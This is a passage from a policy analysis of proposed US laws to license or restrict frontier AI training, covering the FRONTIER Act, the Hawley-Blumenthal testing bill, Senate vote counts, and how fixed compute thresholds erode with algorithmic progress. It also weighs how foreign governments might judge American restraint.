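The bill comes closest to restraining AI with an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Wilful violators could face ten years in prison. These powers are strong, but they would restrain nobody unless the Secretary used them, and a restriction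 would end within three months if a new Secretary did nothing. Under the example statute, by contrast, the ban applies until an official grants a licence.

The emergency power would also be the executive branch's only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it "expressly refers to this section." A later Congress could override that clause by implication, as *Dorsey* shows, but a President could not. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer stretch export-control law to cover such a risk, as it arguably did with Anthropic's models in June.

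Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the outside auditors. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so a new administration could quickly install its own choice. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

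Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a shorter and in some ways tougher bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the Energy Department to test the most advanced AI systems, and nobody could release one without taking part in the tests. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, though, and the bill provides no money to run them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined as a cosponsor in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

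The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A filibuster by 41 senators, which could protect a permanent law from repeal, could instead block renewal and end the programme. The bill would also require the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including any licensing rules it recommended. The bill's sponsors may hope that the temporary programme will produce evidence for a permanent one.

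In a third effort, led by Senate leaders, John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of some unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report, since the senators had published no text. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

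Gold (2026) considered this the bill most likely to advance in 2026 in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried a faster route by asking the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board. Cruz's objection alone blocked it.

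*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the proposal closest to the example statute. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A fixed waiting period could be fairly durable because it would apply without an official's order, although someone would still have to decide which models were "much stronger."

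### Sixty votes and a signature

Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so if they all vote together, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Four Republicans are plausible candidates. Hawley sponsored the testing bill, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill requiring a shut-off switch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Pete Ricketts won in November with support from a group that favours safeguards. Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

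But these senators have not all endorsed the same bill, and those who support testing may not support a licence requirement. The Democrats may also split. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Cantwell is in line to become chair in January. Republicans who want preemption may refuse to vote for a bill without it, and each Democrat who leaves over preemption must be replaced by another Republican. A workable coalition would therefore probably need closer to ten Republicans than four.

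The House would be easier, since Democrats will control it and can schedule the vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker until January, has said that AI companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

The sponsors would then need President Trump's signature, or 67 senators and a two-thirds majority in the House. In September Trump called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" President. Axios reported in December that his adviser David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Thune was more hopeful, and said the President was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

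Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Someone with that view might sign a law that adds to the President's powers but would be less likely to sign one that limits them. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would add to them, while a ban on unlicensed training is closer to limiting them. Trump has wanted preemption since at least 2025, so a deal might combine it with testing and emergency powers. But discretionary powers are the easiest for the next President to abandon.

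A crisis could change these calculations. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws after crises, such as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022, which followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Hawley and Blumenthal similarly cited recent attacks by AI agents when they pressed for a vote in September. Without an incident worse than those attacks, a law on testing and reporting seems possible before 2029, but a licence requirement for training seems unlikely.

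### Four futures for the example statute

Suppose Congress passes the example statute in 2027 anyway and Trump signs it. Trump's appointees would write the first rules and decide the first applications. Democratic majorities in both chambers could protect the office's budget and question its director, but could not choose the director. The administration might therefore be unwilling to carry out the statute from the start.

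The table covers four kinds of government that might take office in or after January 2029. "Hostile" means opposed to the limit. The entries are the author's judgements and assume the drafters added none of the safeguards that would help states or private parties enforce the law.

| Who governs | Prohibition | Licensing office | Funding | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile President, divided Congress | Survives, but stops few training runs | Survives under a lenient director | Survives, probably without growth | Survive at first, then the office loosens them |
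| Hostile President and Congress, 60-vote threshold in place | Text survives, probably with a higher limit or new exemptions | Survives in name | Probably cut | Congress cancels recent ones and the office rewrites the rest |
| Hostile President and Congress, threshold gone | Probably repealed | Probably closed | Ends | Lapse with the statute |
| Friendly President and Congress | Survives, but covers less as technology improves | Survives | Survives | Survive, with updates |

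The text of the prohibition would probably survive in three of the four futures, but it would reliably stop a company from training a dangerous model only in the last.

If Democrats defend the statute and keep the Senate until 2031, as the 2028 map suggests, the worst case for 2029 and 2030 is a hostile President and a divided Congress. The Senate could refuse to repeal the statute or to cancel the office's rules. It could also insist on keeping the office's money in the annual spending bill, although the President might leave posts empty.

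The President's simplest course would be to appoint a director who would approve nearly every licence application. Companies would prefer this to a promise not to prosecute, because a valid licence would protect them under the next President too. They would still have to apply, describe their plans and perhaps pay for an audit, so the public might learn more about large training runs than it would without the statute. A new President in 2033 could appoint a stricter director without asking Congress for anything. But by then companies might have trained and released four years' worth of models that a stricter director would have refused to license.

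If the President and Congress opposed the limit but the Senate kept its 60-vote threshold, forty-one senators could still block a repeal bill. They would find it harder to hold up the annual defence bill over one amendment to the computation limit. If the law capped training runs at 10^26 arithmetic operations, changing a single digit to make the cap 10^28 would allow runs a hundred times larger.

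The majority might well prefer that to repeal. Its members could tell worried voters that the limit was still law, and the largest companies could do most of what they wanted. If the defenders stopped the amendment, the majority could still use reconciliation to cut the fines to zero, and the President could choose the director. The prohibition would then matter mainly to a later government that wanted to enforce it.

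If the President and Congress were hostile to the limit and the Senate had abolished its 60-vote threshold for ending debate, repeal would need 51 senators, or 50 and the Vice President. The failed attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 shows that a party with enough seats can still lose the vote. An AI statute might also have some Republican defenders, and most voters think AI is developing too fast. But the licensing office would have no constituency like the more than ten million adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, and the companies seeking repeal would be rich and well organised. Repeal within two years seems more likely than not, and if it fell a few votes short, the majority could raise the limit instead.

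If the President and Congress supported the statute in January 2029, all four of its parts would probably work, but that support might not last the whole term. If China released a much stronger model, the same leaders might order exemptions for the military and then for its suppliers. They would also struggle to strengthen the statute unless they had 60 votes in the Senate or had ended the filibuster.

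The statute's text could reasonably be expected to last until 2031, and quite possibly through the 2032 election. Its practical effect is much less secure, since the winner of a single presidential election could suspend the limit.

### A fixed number covers less each year

Policy drift would weaken the statute even if the government still supported it. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As algorithms and data improve, developers need less computation to get the same performance, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those that worried Congress.

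Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the speed of this change in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). In language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. If *H* is the halving time in months, a model that took 10^26 operations when the statute passed would take this many operations after *t* months:

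C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/H)

The table shows how far the requirement would fall if the trend continued.

| Halving time | Operations needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, after four years a company could match the original model with one sixty-fourth of the computation, far below the limit. Or it could train up to the limit without a licence and get a model that would have taken 6.4 × 10^27 operations when Congress passed the law. The estimate is uncertain, especially for models unlike those in the study, but even the slowest rate in the table would cut the computation needed by about 90% in four years.

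How long a fixed limit based on the size of training runs stays useful depends on what Congress wanted to prevent. If the main danger comes from the most advanced system in the world, the limit might remain useful for years, because the biggest developers may keep increasing the size of their runs and the statute could still cover their newest models. But if the danger comes from any model good enough to help someone build a biological weapon, the limit would fail once smaller companies could train such a model in a run too small for the statute to cover.

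The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse. It directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the threshold. Those advances are a reason to lower it, but the Act permits only increases, presumably because its sponsors wanted to keep ordinary models out of the system as computation became cheaper.

The bill's spending thresholds could also become outdated. Many of its duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. The strictest apply only above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. If training gets cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model while spending too little to be covered. The bill does count computation used for later fine-tuning, so a developer could not stay under the 10^26 threshold by splitting training into stages.

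Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That is as hard as passing a new law. The Secretary alone could not weaken the limit by raising the threshold or tighten it by lowering the threshold.

The example statute has the same weakness, and companies that had learned to train powerful models just below the limit would lobby against any amendment to lower it. Opponents of the limit could wait instead of trying to repeal it.

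Congress could avoid this by writing a schedule into the statute. Suppose the limit started at 10^26 operations and halved every year unless Congress passed a law to stop it. After four years it would be about 6.3 × 10^24. That is still higher than the eight-month estimate would require, but opponents would now need the votes to stop the decline. Because the schedule would be statutory, Congress also could not cancel it through the Congressional Review Act.

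An automatic schedule could also make the limit too strict. If progress in efficiency slowed, the limit might start to cover university projects and ordinary business software, and each new applicant might support repeal. The drafters could let the office pause the schedule for a year at a time, though a hostile director would probably pause it every year.

A test of what a model can do would avoid the need to guess the rate of progress. But a company can count operations before it starts training, while it can test a model's abilities only after some training. Combining the two seems better, with a falling computation limit for training and a capability test before release.

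### What a foreign government could infer

Other countries may hold back their own AI developers only if they expect the United States to keep holding back its own. International relations scholars call a commitment credible if the other side believes the state will keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

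One difficulty is called type shift. In the standard models, a state has a fixed type, such as peaceful or aggressive, and a peaceful state can reveal its type by making a sacrifice that an aggressive state would not accept. Real governments change type when leaders leave office or change their minds. A foreign government might believe one President's promise and still not know what the next one wants.

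A statute partly solves this problem because it stays in force when the leaders change. It does what Patell and Guest call tying hands, which means giving leaders more to lose if they later break a commitment. A President who wanted to repeal the limit would have to win public votes in both chambers, and foreign diplomats could follow the debate.

But a President who only wanted to stop enforcing the limit would lose much less. China has experience of this, since the TikTok law concerned a Chinese company and American companies ignored it for a year with the President's approval. A Chinese official would therefore have good reason to give less weight to the text of an AI statute than to how the licensing office behaved. Refusing a licence to a large American company would be much better evidence than the vote by which Congress passed the law, because it would show that the government was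 willing to give something up to enforce the limit.

Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. If the next generation of AI brought decisive military power, the gain might be enormous, and the usual political backlash would seem minor. They call this the power shift problem. A limit may therefore be least credible when a breakthrough seems close, which is also when other countries would most need to rely on it.

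Still, a partly credible limit has value. Patell and Guest note that rivals may be unsure how powerful AI will become, so a modest increase in their confidence could prevent drastic action. The reassurance might also need to last "only long enough for the strategic situation to change." If a foreign government mainly wanted time to improve its own safety research, four years of real American restraint could be useful, even if it expected the policy to end.

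A treaty would make it diplomatically harder to abandon the limit, though American courts would still follow a later statute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty in which the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computation used in training, with little except their reputations to hold them to it. A country with no lawful way out might cheat, so Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice.

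The four-month figure comes from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. In Finke's example, a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up, and the members should be able to respond before it finishes building. An American exit would come with less warning, because American companies already have data centres large enough to train models above 10^26 operations, and the example statute would let them keep the hardware to run existing models. If a President announced that enforcement had ended, a company could begin a forbidden training run within days.

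A rule that only restricts training leaves very little time between a change of policy in Washington and its effects. A credible agreement would therefore need some control over AI hardware, or at least give other countries access to information about how companies were using it.

Finke also considers a fixed term, after which the members vote on whether to continue. A fixed term is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to end can prepare by buying chips and planning larger training runs. American presidential elections could have a similar effect under a permanent statute. If the leading candidate in 2028 promised to stop enforcing the limit, companies could prepare for January 2029, and a rival government that saw this might start preparing too.

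Finke prefers a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely resuming development. That would suit the American system fairly well if the first period ended before a new President took office. Other countries would then be relying on a government they could observe, and could decide whether to renew after seeing whether it had enforced its own law.
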